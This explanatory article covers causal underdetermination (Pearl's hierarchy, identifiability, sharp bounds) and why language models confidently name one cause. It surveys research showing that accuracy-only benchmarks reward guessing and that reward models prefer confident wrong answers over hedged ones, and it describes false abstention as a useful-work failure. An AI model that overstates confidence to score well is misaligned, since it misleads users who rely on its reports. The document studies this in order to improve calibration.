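# Overconfidence of language models in single causal explanations when the evidence underdetermines the answer

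## What it means for evidence to leave the cause open

A causal question is *underdetermined* when two or more incompatible answers fit all the available evidence equally well. When someone asks why sales fell or why a patient got worse, a large language model can be overconfident by firmly naming one cause even though the question is underdetermined. Models can also fail in the opposite direction, by declining to name a cause that the evidence does establish. Recognising either failure requires a standard for what a given body of evidence can settle. Philosophers of science, econometricians, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl and his collaborators have supplied most of that standard.

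Underdetermined evidence rules out some explanations but fits more than one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates this with a shopping bill. Someone spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The bill rules out six oranges, but it fits one orange with eight apples, two oranges with six apples, and several other combinations. All the explanations within a defined space that fit the observations form the *admissible set*. The entry also distinguishes transient underdetermination, which further evidence could remove, from permanent underdetermination, which would survive all possible evidence. The cases that matter for language models are almost all transient, because someone could in principle find the missing fact.

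The encyclopedia's causal example concerns children who play violent video games and are aggressive on the playground. The games may make them aggressive, children already prone to aggression may seek out such games, or something else, such as being bullied, may cause both. To put invented numbers on the example, let X=1 mean that a child often plays violent games and Y=1 that the child is aggressive. Half the children play, so P(X=1) = 0.5. Among players, 80% are aggressive, so P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.8. Among the others, 20% are aggressive, so P(Y=1 | X=0) = 0.2. Out of every 100 children, 40 play and are aggressive, 10 play and are calm, 10 do not play and are aggressive, and 40 do not play and are calm.

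### Causal graphs, interventions and the three rungs

A *causal graph* is a diagram in which an arrow from A to B means that A directly causes B. It shows directions but no quantities. A *structural causal model* adds the equations and chance terms that produce each variable. *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008) uses a version in which a function computes each observable variable from other variables and from unobserved background factors, which follow a probability distribution. Each function represents a separate mechanism, so changing one leaves the others unchanged.

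That last property lets us define what it means to act on the world. An *intervention*, written do(X=1), deletes the equation that normally determines X and sets X to 1 from outside. On the graph, it erases every arrow that points into X. If a school got every child to play, that would be do(X=1). Observing the children who happen to play is different, because the usual causes of playing have already influenced them. When a common cause influences both X and Y, observing and intervening can give different answers. This is called *confounding*, and the common cause is a confounder.

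Pearl sorts causal questions onto three rungs:

- *Association*: how likely is a child who plays to be aggressive? In symbols, P(Y | X).
- *Intervention*: how many children would be aggressive if all of them played? In symbols, P(Y | do(X)).
- *Counterfactual*: this child plays and is aggressive; would he have been calm had he never played?

The counterfactual question refers to two conflicting worlds, one in which the child played and one in which he did not, and no experiment can run both on the same child. According to Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), a model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer interventional and associational ones. The reverse does not hold in general, so survey data, which are associational, can answer interventional or counterfactual questions only with added assumptions.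 *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) adds that interventional questions are typically about the future, while counterfactual ones are about something that has already occurred. Most of the "why did this happen" questions people ask chatbots are about past events.

### Three stories behind one table

Each of the three readings of the playground data can produce the table exactly.

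In the games story, a coin toss decides who plays. A child who plays becomes aggressive with probability 0.8, and a child who does not play becomes aggressive with probability 0.2. In the temperament story, half the children are already aggressive. Aggressive children take up the games with probability 0.8, and calm ones with probability 0.2. Both stories give 40 aggressive players per 100 children, because the calculation is 0.5 × 0.8 whichever variable comes first. In the bullying story, half the children are bullied. A bullied child plays with probability of about 0.887 and, independently, is aggressive with the same probability. For a child who is not bullied, both probabilities are about 0.113. The share of children who both play and are aggressive is half of 0.887² + 0.113², which is again 0.4.

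The games story predicts a different result from the other two when someone intervenes. Under the games story, making every child play raises the share of aggressive children to 80%, and stopping them all lowers it to 20%. Under the temperament story, aggression no longer affects who plays once the school decides, so half the children remain aggressive either way. The bullying story gives the same result, since changing who plays doesn't change the bullying.

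| Story | Causal graph | Share aggressive if every child plays | Share aggressive if no child plays | Effect of X on Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | X → Y | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Temperament | Y → X | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bullying (hidden factor U) | X ← U → Y | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Causal models are *observationally equivalent* if they predict the same observational data, even though they may differ in what they predict about an intervention. The formal definition goes back to Verma and Pearl's *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* (1990), which calls two graphs equivalent if they can produce exactly the same set of probability distributions. X → Y and Y → X are equivalent by Bayes' rule: P(x)P(y | x) = P(x, y) = P(y)P(x | y), so the probabilities for one graph determine those for the other. The paper's abstract says that no experiment could distinguish equivalent models, which is misleading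 on a modern reading because the definition compares only passively observed distributions. An experiment that assigned games at random would distinguish the games story from the temperament story. Verma and Pearl extend their criterion to graphs with unobserved variables, and by that criterion the bullying graph, with bullying unrecorded, is equivalent to the other two.

Observational data can distinguish some causal graphs from others. Take three variables, a, b and c, with a linked to b and b linked to c. If the arrows run in a chain, or both run outward from b, then a and c become independent once b is fixed. If both arrows run into b, a and c are independent to start with. Verma and Pearl prove that two graphs without hidden variables are equivalent exactly when they have the same links and the same places where arrows from two unlinked variables meet at a third. So observational data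 alone can sometimes fix the direction of an arrow, provided that the independencies in the data are not coincidences of the parameters. "Correlation does not imply causation" is therefore too strong as a rule for all data, though it is sound advice for two variables. Still, Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Järvisalo (2015) note that even complete methods for discovering a graph from data tend to leave it underdetermined.

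### What the table does settle

Other models are possible besides the three stories, such as one with both an arrow from games to aggression and a hidden factor. The effect could then take many values, though not every value. The economist Charles Manski recommends first finding out what one can learn from the data with no prior information, and only then what each assumption adds (*Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, 1992).

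If every child played, nothing would change for the half who already do. Of these, 80% are aggressive, which contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to the share of all children who would be aggressive. Nobody has observed how the other half would behave if they played. They could add anything from 0, if none were aggressive, to 0.5, if all were, so P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) lies between 0.4 and 0.9. Likewise, if no child played, the current non-players would contribute 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and the current players between 0 and 0.5, so P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) lies between 0.1 and 0.6. The effect of playing is the first probability minus the second, so it lies between 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

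*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) gives the general formula: P(x, y) ≤ P(y | do(x)) ≤ 1 − P(x, y′), where y′ means that the outcome did not occur. It also proves that the bounds are sharp, so nobody can narrow them without further assumptions. The lower end of −0.2 corresponds to a school in which every non-player would be calm if he took up the games and every player would be aggressive if he gave them up, which is far-fetched but consistent with the table.

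Manski shows that for a yes-or-no outcome, the interval for the effect always has a width of 1, half the width of the range possible without any data, which runs from −1 to 1. The interval always contains zero, so data of this kind alone can never establish whether a cause raises or lowers the outcome, however strong the correlation.

### Identifiability, and why a larger sample does not help

A causal quantity is *identifiable* if the stated assumptions and unlimited data of the given kind would determine a single value for it. Shpitser and Pearl's exact definition uses a description T that all the models under consideration satisfy (usually a causal graph), the available information θ, and the quantity of interest φ. The quantity φ is identifiable from θ given T if one can compute it uniquely from θ in every such model, so that models which agree on θ also agree on φ. The usual way to show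 that φ is not identifiable is therefore to find two models that satisfy T and agree on θ but differ on φ. If T allows any of the three playground graphs, the games story and the bullying story are such a pair.

Identifiability therefore depends on assumptions, and the same table can settle the question if the assumptions change. If the school tossed a coin to decide who plays, no arrow enters X, and the effect is 0.6. A model that warned about hidden factors in this case would be wrong. Measuring the confounder can also help. Suppose that bullying is the only common cause and that a survey records it. One then compares players with non-players among bullied children, does the same among the rest, and averages the two differences, weighted by group size. In the bullying story both differences are zero. This is the back-door criterion, so called because it blocks the paths that start with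 an arrow into X. Even if the confounder stays hidden, one can sometimes identify the effect when X acts on Y entirely through a measured intermediate variable that meets certain conditions (the front-door criterion).

Shpitser and Pearl prove that the effect of X on Y is not identifiable in a graph with an arrow from X to Y, an unobserved common cause of both, and no other variables. This is the simplest graph in which identification fails. They also give a complete algorithm, which either returns a formula for the effect or finds the part of the graph that makes a formula impossible. Some builders of test cases for language models use this algorithm to label their questions.

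A larger sample of the same kind would not settle the cause. Manski separates two difficulties in drawing conclusions from data. Identification concerns what one could conclude from a sample of unlimited size, and statistical inference concerns the weaker conclusions that a finite sample allows. In the playground example, the observed difference of 0.6 between players and non-players has a 95% margin of error of roughly 0.16 with 100 children and under 0.002 with a million. The interval for the effect of the games runs from −0.2 to 0.8 in both cases, apart from sampling noise at its ends. All three stories predict the correlation, however precisely it is measured, so adding five more surveys of the same kind to a chatbot's prompt would not help it choose between them.

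New knowledge about the children would help, as would a new way of gathering data, such as a randomised trial or a record of bullying. Until then, wrong assumptions can go undetected. Manski constructs a case in which a treatment benefits everyone by the same amount, but only people with poor prospects receive it. A researcher who assumes that treatment was assigned as if at random concludes that it does harm. Without prior information, no data of this kind can refute that assumption.

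### What caused this one event

So far the question has been about a general effect across many children. Someone who asks a chatbot "why" usually wants the cause of one event, which is harder to establish. For example, if Ben plays violent games and is aggressive, the question is whether the games made him aggressive.

Suppose the games story is true and everyone knows it. Tian and Pearl define the *probability of necessity* as the probability that the outcome would have been absent without the cause, given that both occurred. For Ben it lies between 0.75 and 1, and two imaginary schools show why. In the first, 60% of children are aggressive only if they play, 20% are aggressive regardless and 20% never are. If all of them played, 80 in 100 would be aggressive, 60 of them because of the games, which gives 0.75. In the second, 80% are aggressive only if they play and 20% only if they do not,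 so every aggressive player is aggressive because of the games, which gives 1. In both schools, a perfect randomised trial would find aggression in 80% of players and 20% of non-players. If we assume that the games never stop a child from being aggressive, we can rule out the second school, and the probability for Ben is exactly 0.75.

An average effect of zero also doesn't rule out the games as the cause in Ben's case. Suppose a trial finds that half the children are aggressive whether or not they play, as the temperament and bullying explanations predict. Applied to the trial and the original survey together, Tian and Pearl's formula bounds the probability that the games caused Ben's aggression between 0 and 0.25. The games could be responsible for a quarter of the aggressive players if they calmed an equal number of other children. The survey alone, with no assumptions, gives bounds of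 0 and 1, which rule out nothing. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (Shu and Li, 2026) extends this work by proving sharp bounds for causes and outcomes that take more than two values, given experimental and observational data.

Some events also have more than one sufficient cause. In an example from *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008), two arsonists may each have dropped a match in a dry forest, and either match would burn it down. An investigator knows the causal graph and the equation, knows that nothing else can have started the fire, and finds the forest burnt. The first arsonist, the second, or both may have dropped a match. Halpern and Pearl define an explanation as a fact that the asker does not yet know for certain and that would, if true, be a cause of the event in every situation the asker considers possible. Both "the first arsonist did it" and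 "the second arsonist did it" qualify, and the cause remains open even though the causal model is complete.

If a witness then establishes that both arsonists dropped matches, the facts are settled, but it is still a mistake to ask for *the* cause. Either match alone would have burnt the forest. Halpern and Pearl count each match as a cause, so it is correct to name the first arsonist as a cause but false to name him as the only one.

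### Where the error lies

An answer that names the games as the cause may be correct, since that is one of the explanations the evidence allows. It is still overconfident if it presents the explanation as established when the evidence does not distinguish it from its rivals. *Epistemic overreach* is the term for an explanation that implies more than the supplied evidence supports, whether or not the explanation is true.

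The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts two well-known cases in which a planet's orbit departed from Newtonian predictions. Astronomers supposed that an unseen planet was affecting the orbit of Uranus, and in 1846 the search for it turned up Neptune. They also postulated a planet, Vulcan, to explain the orbit of Mercury, but Vulcan did not exist, and general relativity later explained the orbit. An unseen planet was a reasonable hypothesis in both cases, but certainty about it before anyone had looked would have been unwarranted, even for Uranus, where the hypothesis was true.

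If several stories predict the observations equally well, then by Bayes' rule the observations don't change their relative odds. Someone who gave the games story a probability of one half before seeing the survey, and the other two a quarter each, should still give it one half afterwards. Confidence of 95% would be too high unless something other than the survey supported it. Scoring single answers as right or wrong is therefore not enough, so researchers examine calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often a model is right.

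People make this mistake too. In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, Manski (2020) criticises economists for reporting exact predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions, and suggests that professional incentives tempt them to do this. One of the practices he lists is "dueling certitudes", in which analysts make contradictory predictions based on different assumptions, and each states theirs without doubt.

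A model makes a *missed abstention* when it answers a question that the evidence cannot settle, and a *false abstention* when it declines to answer one that the evidence does settle. The two errors are equally serious. A model that answered every causal question with "there could be other factors" would never claim more than the evidence supports, but it would be of little use to anyone who had run a good experiment.

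### Four defensible replies, and the place of background knowledge

When the evidence leaves the cause open, a careful respondent can *abstain*, saying that the survey does not show whether the games cause aggression. Some tests treat this as the correct answer. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026), a benchmark of causal questions for AI systems that analyse data, does so wherever the causal graph does not identify the effect. But a bare refusal leaves out what the evidence does show.

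Listing the alternatives preserves more of the uncertainty. The games may cause aggression, aggressive children may choose the games, or something like bullying may cause both. Halpern and Pearl accept that "either A or B, but I don't know which" makes sense as a statement, but they exclude such disjunctions from their formal definition of an explanation. A list of every possible cause tells the asker nothing new, since she already knew that one of them must have operated. A list missing just one candidate would count as informative, and they find that distinction artificial. In practice, a list is useful to someone who had thought of only one explanation.

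A *conditional answer* specifies which cause follows under which further assumption or fact. If nothing influences both gaming and aggression, and aggression does not lead children to the games, then the games raise aggression by 60 percentage points; if bullying accounts for the whole correlation, they have no effect on it. Such an answer also shows what one would have to find out. Similarly, in Halpern and Pearl's treatment of explanation under an uncertain causal model, an explanation pairs a piece of causal information with a fact. A conditional answer states the causal information as an assumption. Their example is paresis, a disease that develops only in people who have had syphilis for a long time, and in few of those. Someone who knows this can already infer the explanation for a patient's paresis. For someone who does not, the explanation has to include both the link between the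 diseases and the fact that the patient had syphilis.

Finally, one can *give bounds*. The effect of the games lies between −0.2 and 0.8. This range is wide, but it holds without any assumption, and a respondent can show how an assumption would narrow it. For example, if the games never make any child calmer, Tian and Pearl's formulas raise the lower bound to 0 and leave the upper bound at 0.8. Identification is therefore, as Manski puts it, "not an all-or-nothing proposition". Bounds suit questions about quantities. They are less useful for deciding which of two arsonists to arrest, though one can still bound a probability in that case.

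All four replies assume that the respondent has no other evidence favouring one story, but often there is some. Time order is the clearest example. If records show that the children took up the games before any of them became aggressive, that rules out the temperament story. The bullying story remains possible because, as Verma and Pearl point out, one can still suppose an unknown common cause when the timing contradicts an arrow. Earlier research can also favour one story. Shpitser and Pearl use smoking as their example of rival causal stories, since a gene that disposed people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer would produce the same correlation as smoking that causes cancer. The correlation alone doesn't settle the cause, but a model can justifiably answer "smoking causes lung cancer" because it can draw on decades of other evidence. It should say that it is doing so.

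Background knowledge may also support an explanation without proving it. In another of Halpern and Pearl's examples, Victoria is tanned, and the possible reasons include a holiday in the Canary Islands and a tanning salon. A holiday there would explain the tan only if it was sunny. With a 90% chance of sun, they call the holiday a partial explanation with a goodness of 0.9. The probability that she took the holiday is a separate number, and a respondent who says "probably the holiday" needs grounds for both numbers.

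## Why a language model tends to give one explanation

Suppose a parent shows a chatbot the playground survey, and it replies that violent games are making the children aggressive. The survey fits two other explanations equally well, so it can't be the source of the chatbot's certainty. Researchers have proposed several possible sources: the random sampling of replies, tests that reward guessing, raters who like a confident tone, training text that gives one explanation at a time, and the tendency for later sentences in a text to support earlier claims. More than one may operate at once.

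These proposals have to explain two behaviours, naming a single cause and sounding sure of it. A model can do one without the other. The answer "Probably the games, though the survey can't show it" names one cause but admits the evidence is limited. A list of three causes can still be overconfident if it implies that there are no others.

Most of the proposals concern how developers build models. A developer first *pretrains* a model on a vast body of text, adjusting it to predict each next token (a word or part of a word). *Post-training* then turns the model into an assistant, partly by rewarding answers that a grader marks correct or that people prefer. To answer a question, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats.

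### One reply is one draw

A model usually picks its tokens at random, so its whole reply is a random draw from the replies it could have given. If a model blames the games in 70% of its replies, temperament in 20% and bullying in 10%, about seven parents in ten will be told that the games are the cause. Each parent sees one explanation with no sign of the others, because the model's uncertainty shows only across many replies.

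Pretraining tends to make a language model give one explanation. Pietsch (2026) goes through the calculation in *Words as Difference Makers*, a philosophical account of how language models learn causal structure from text. If a token follows a certain context with frequency y in the training text, and the model gives it probability x, the average loss is −y ln x − (1 − y) ln(1 − x). This is lowest when x = y, so training pushes the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the text. If 70% of the training passages blame the games, the model therefore learns to blame the games about 70% of the time, but this doesn't teach it to write that the games are 70% likely to be responsible.

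Asking a model repeatedly should produce the other explanations, but it may take a great many attempts. In *HypoSpace*, a benchmark that asks models for many explanations of the same observations, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) derive a limit on how many different explanations repeated sampling can be expected to find. Suppose a model draws N explanations independently from a fixed distribution over the admissible set, and explanation h has probability p(h). All N draws miss h with probability (1 − p(h))^N, so at least one draw finds it with probability 1 − (1 − p(h))^N. Summing this over all admissible explanations gives the expected number of different ones found.

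Now split the set into K favoured explanations, which together have probability a, and the rest, which share 1 − a. Each favoured explanation adds at most 1 to the total, so together they add at most K. Each of the others adds at most N × p(h), because the chance of finding it at least once can't exceed the sum of its chances on the separate draws. Together the others add at most N(1 − a). The expected number of different explanations is therefore at most

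K + N(1 − a).

If three favoured explanations carry 98% of the probability, 50 draws will produce on average at most 3 + 50 × 0.02 = 4 distinct explanations, or 8% of an admissible set of 50. A model that gave all 50 equal probability would produce about 32 of them in the same number of draws. Doubling the draws to 100 raises the limit only to 5, and the model would need at least 1,100 draws to produce half the set on average. More draws will never produce an explanation to which the model gives zero probability.

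A model's answers can all be valid while this happens, since each of the three favourites fits the evidence. Chen and colleagues found that the models they tested mostly gave admissible explanations but covered a smaller share of the admissible set as it grew. They note that the limit applies to any sufficiently concentrated generator, not only to language models. It also assumes independent draws, but in their benchmark the model sees its earlier proposals. A model that used this history to avoid repeating itself could exceed the limit, so low coverage in the benchmark suggests that unlucky sampling isn't the only cause.

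Sampling explains why a model gives the same few explanations when asked a question repeatedly. It explains much less well why a single reply gives only one cause, because one reply can list several. If a model nearly always gives one cause when it could have given three, something must have made one-cause replies more probable before sampling. The derivation also does not concern tone, so the same limit would hold for a model that began every answer with "perhaps".

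### Tests that give no credit for doubt

Most tests of language models mark each answer right or wrong and treat "I don't know" as wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this teaches models to guess, much as an exam without negative marking teaches students to fill in every blank. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns 0, so answering is better whenever p is above zero. A model that gives the games story a probability of one half would earn half a point on average by answering "the games". Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns a hundredth of a point more on average than abstaining.

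The paper proves this for any beliefs the test-taker may hold, as long as every abstention scores 0 and some other response scores 1. Nine of the ten well-known benchmarks it checked gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, though its rubric might still score an admission of ignorance below a fair answer containing fabrications.

A penalty for errors changes when it is best to answer. If a wrong answer loses L points, an answer with probability p of being right scores p − L(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of systems that look up documents before they answer, uses a penalty of 4 so that answering is worthwhile only at 80% confidence or above.

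| Points lost for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Expected score at 50% confidence | Expected score at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −1 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 80% | −1.5 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 90% | −4 | 0.50 |

The last column shows that someone with good evidence should answer at every penalty in the table, so the scheme discourages guessing without rewarding a model that refuses every question. A heavy enough penalty would make even someone who is 95% confident decline to answer, so the penalty has to suit the stakes.

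Santosh Vempala, a co-author, described the 2025 work as "entirely theoretical" (Vempala's talk, also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*). A newer version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds an experiment in which Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 4,326 short factual questions. The researchers tested a simple remedy in which the model answers twice, compares its answers and abstains if they conflict. When only accuracy counted, the remedy lowered every model's score. GPT-5 fell from 0.49 to 0.42, for instance, because some of the answers it withheld would have been right. When each error lost a point, the remedy raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28, an improvement that a developer looking only at accuracy would have rejected.

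The experiment also varied whether the question stated how answers would be scored. Under a rubric equivalent to losing one point per error, all four models scored higher when the question stated the rubric than when it did not, with Grok 4 rising from 0.02 to 0.22. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four still scored below zero, which is worse than never answering. Some of the guessing therefore depends on the model's assumptions about the scoring, but some persists even when the rules are stated.

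This carries over only partly to causal questions. A birthday has a definite answer, even if the model doesn't know it, but a perfect reasoner given only the playground survey would still be in doubt. In Kalai and colleagues' 2025 theory, whether a response is an error depends only on the prompt and the response, and the theory excludes cases where the right answer depends on context missing from both. A causal question that turns on unrecorded bullying is close to such a case. The arithmetic still applies if the answer key lists one cause, as it might if the examiner knows how the case really ended. It no longer applies if the key lists "the survey can't settle this" as correct, since abstaining then earns the mark.

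Grading also does more to explain why a model answers instead of abstaining than why it sounds confident. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) analyses several ways to reward a model that states its confidence along with its answer. A reward for correctness alone doesn't push the stated confidence up or down, because the reward is the same whatever number the model gives. Similarly, a grader that looks only for the final answer should give "the games, at a guess" the same mark as "definitely the games". If models trained under such a grader sound certain, something other than the grading must be the cause.

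### Raters and reward models

Preference training could teach a language model to sound overconfident. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters mistake a confident tone for competence, the assistant learns to use that tone. *The Polite Liar* (2025), a philosophical essay, makes this argument and claims that raters often prefer a confident, slightly wrong answer to a hedged, accurate one. The essay draws on earlier literature and presents no new data. *I-CALM* (2026) also cites earlier findings that preference training can amplify overconfident language.

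The best direct evidence concerns the reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, four of which were near the top of the field. They wrote each answer in two ways, as a plain statement and after the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A good reward model should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, then a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong one last. All five scored the plain wrong answer higher than the hedged wrong one. When only the correct answer was hedged, the reward models' accuracy at picking it also dropped, by an average of 22.6%.

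Fein and colleagues then altered the reward models. For each model, they took the average difference between its internal activations for hedged and plain answers, which is a direction in its activation space, and removed that direction from its calculations. The penalty for hedging shrank in all five models. Each model still scored the plain version higher on questions where it distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and it scored the hedged version higher on questions it got wrong. Average accuracy on a standard test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. So the penalty was at least partly a response to wording, separable from the model's assessment of correctness.

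Removing a general preference for confident statements was less reliable. The researchers labeled answers as low, medium or high confidence and measured how well each reward model's preferred label matched its accuracy. The full correction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model. In another, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, apparently because it also removed useful information.

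These findings leave two gaps in explaining why a chatbot would blame violent games. Fein and colleagues did not examine how far assistants pick up the bias from the reward models that train them, and their questions all had right answers. A hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure" expresses uncertainty without giving a reason for it, whereas a good reply about the survey would point out that nobody recorded bullying. Reward models might treat that kind of reply differently, since it contains more information than the plain one. The preference-training account would be weaker if they did, or if assistants were just as prone to giving single causes before preference training as after it.

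There is less evidence about human readers. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people working with an AI partner accepted 59% of its wrong answers when it stated them plainly and 34% when the experimenters added a hedge to those answers. Their acceptance of correct answers, which carried no hedge, hardly changed. When the hedges came from the model's own estimate of its uncertainty, some were attached to correct answers, and people accepted fewer of those too, though the differences in that condition were not statistically significant. A developer who counted accepted answers as successes would have a reason to train hedges away. But a person who decides not to act on a hedged answer may still rate it well because they appreciate the warning.

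### Stories in the training text

A newspaper report on a factory fire usually has room for only one cause, and an official inquiry exists to find one. Histories are more mixed because historians argue with each other, but a short summary often keeps only one explanation. If most of a model's training text is like this, the most common way to continue a question that begins with "why" is to give one cause. The calculation in Pietsch's paper shows why the model would do the same, since training matches its output to the frequencies in its text. This argument tends to assume that such texts usually commit to one cause, which one could check by counting.

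Zečević and colleagues made the "causal parrots" argument in 2023. As Roy and Parbhoo (2026) summarise it in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, language models recite correlations between causal facts in their training data and do no causal inference of their own. If so, a model trained on many statements that violent games make children aggressive may repeat that claim when shown a survey, whatever the survey contains.

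Some experiments fit this picture. Roy and Parbhoo cite a study by Zhang and colleagues (2023) in which models could recall causal relations they had memorised but failed to infer new ones from statistics. They also cite Jin and colleagues (2024), who tested models on Corr2Cause, a benchmark that lists which variables are correlated and asks whether a causal claim follows. Models trained for the task did well, but their performance collapsed when the researchers renamed the variables. The names don't affect the logic, so those models must have relied on surface features of the problems. However, these were early models, and their failures at inference don't show that they were overconfident.

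Roy and Parbhoo propose a deeper reason for the failures. They prove that when a model represents two causal hypotheses almost identically, a certain class of predictors must give them almost the same score. The proof covers a simplified kind of training in which the model's internal features barely change. One of their examples also undermines their conclusion. They state that a chain, V1 → V2 → V3, and a fork, V1 ← V2 → V3, are not equivalent. By Verma and Pearl's criterion they are, so the evidence in that example can't distinguish them. Nearly equal scores should also make a model undecided, so the theorem might explain why a model can't tell which cause is right, but it doesn't explain why the model sounds confident.

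Pietsch has a different account of how models handle text that fits more than one explanation. For example, one training sentence might say that the English *word* "dog" translates to the *German* "Hund", and another that the English *token* "cat" translates to the *French* "chat". Three things changed (word to token, dog to cat, German to French), and the pair doesn't show which change led to the new ending. A model could learn an elaborate rule without evidence for it, but such rules often fail on new text. Pietsch argues that the network's design discourages them. Where a layer has fewer nodes than the one before it, the model has to compress what it passes on, which favors a simple option, such as treating the three changed words as one unit.

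If Pietsch is right, models have a built-in way of resolving underdetermination in favour of simplicity, but this simplicity lies in how the network represents patterns of words. A compact representation can produce a long list of causes as easily as a short one. Pietsch doesn't claim otherwise, and his argument is philosophical, with no experiment. He also expects underdetermination to decrease as text becomes more varied. In his example, rain makes the street wet, and raincoats accompany a wet street 95% of the time. Training eventually teaches a model to ignore the raincoats, because relying on them causes errors in the remaining cases. The model can't learn this if no passage distinguishes the effect of rain from that of raincoats.

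Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining alone leads to errors on arbitrary facts, even when every training document is true. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The cause of last month's outage at a small company is also likely to appear once or not at all. The parallel is loose because causes, unlike birthdays, follow patterns, but it suggests how a model could produce a plausible cause for an event it has no record of.

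An event too recent or too obscure to appear in the training text would be harder for the causal-parrots account to explain. A model that still confidently named one cause couldn't be repeating the story of that event, though it could be repeating the form of such stories, which is harder to rule out.

### Defending the cause already named

A language model chooses each token based on the ones before it. Once it has written "The games are making the children aggressive because", the most likely continuation is a reason why games cause aggression, not another explanation such as bullying. The finished reply contains a claim and several remarks supporting it, and if someone then asks how confident the model is, its answer will also depend on those remarks. On this account, even a slight preference for one opening word can lead the model to write a one-sided argument.

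Psychologists have found something similar in people. Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed experiments in which people believed a hypothesis more after having to explain or imagine it as though it were true. He proposed that the task makes people temporarily adopt the hypothesis as a frame of reference, which then affects how they see the problem and interpret the evidence. Explaining why the opposite might be true can weaken the effect.

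Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and Probability in Causal Explanation*, asked participants to choose between explanations with one cause and explanations with two. They favoured the single cause, and switched to two only when given disproportionately strong evidence that two were more likely. Some of those who chose a simple but unlikely explanation later overestimated how common its cause was.

Neither finding shows that language models work the same way. Lombrozo's result may matter more for the earlier proposals, since the people who write the training text and rate the answers prefer single causes. The result also concerns the number of causes in an explanation, and the games, temperament and bullying stories each have one, so a preference for simplicity wouldn't help anyone choose among them.

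The nearest evidence from language models comes from Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*. They gave models science questions in batches of ten. In one condition, the model answered the questions and estimated how many it had got right. In the other, it only estimated how many it could answer correctly, and the researchers collected its answers separately. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. When the models didn't have to answer first, the gap averaged over nine sets of questions fell from 24.7 to 14.5 percentage points for Llama-3-70B, from 38.7 to 13.8 for Claude 3 Sonnet and from 17.9 to 13.2 for GPT-4o.

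We would expect this if giving an answer raised a model's confidence in it. But leaving out the answer seems to have lowered confidence everywhere, including where high confidence was justified. On college biology, Llama-3-70B got about 90% of the questions right under both methods, but its calibration error rose from 5.0 to 17.1 when the answer was left out. Xu and colleagues suggest a different mechanism, in which producing facts interferes with judging confidence, so the model defaults to a standard figure. They tested models from 2024 on multiple-choice questions, which did not require the models to defend an explanation.

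A closer test, based on Koehler's idea, would assign a model one cause at random, have it argue for that cause, and then ask it how likely each cause is. If the model were more confident in whichever cause it had been assigned, early commitment would be affecting its judgment. If it favored the same cause regardless of which one it had argued for, its first choice would reflect an existing preference.

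### What researchers have changed, and what they have only observed

The coin-toss design is an intervention in the sense used in the previous section, and the same standard applies to all of these proposals. A model's habits may correlate with how developers trained it without the training causing them.

Some evidence from tasks in which several explanations fit suggests that sampling contributes to a model's tendency to give one explanation. Chen and colleagues used a stratified form of decoding to draw a model's explanations, which partly reversed the loss of coverage. Because the recovery was only partial, there may be other causes.

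Researchers have also changed the incentives to guess, both in the prompt, as in Kalai and colleagues' experiment, and during training. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) sets out a training reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and minus λ for an error. Setting λ to zero restores the usual regime, in which the model always answers. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains models to meet a stated confidence target and reports competitive calibration, with general abilities largely preserved. Incentives can therefore change how readily a model answers, but this doesn't show that the old incentives produced the habit, because a penalty might suppress guessing that began in pretraining. Most of the questions in this work also had one checkable answer.

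The intervention on preference training changed only the reward model. To test the effect on an assistant's answers, someone would have to train one assistant with the original reward model and another with the corrected one, then compare how they answer underdetermined questions. The only test of early commitment, by Xu and colleagues, is indirect.

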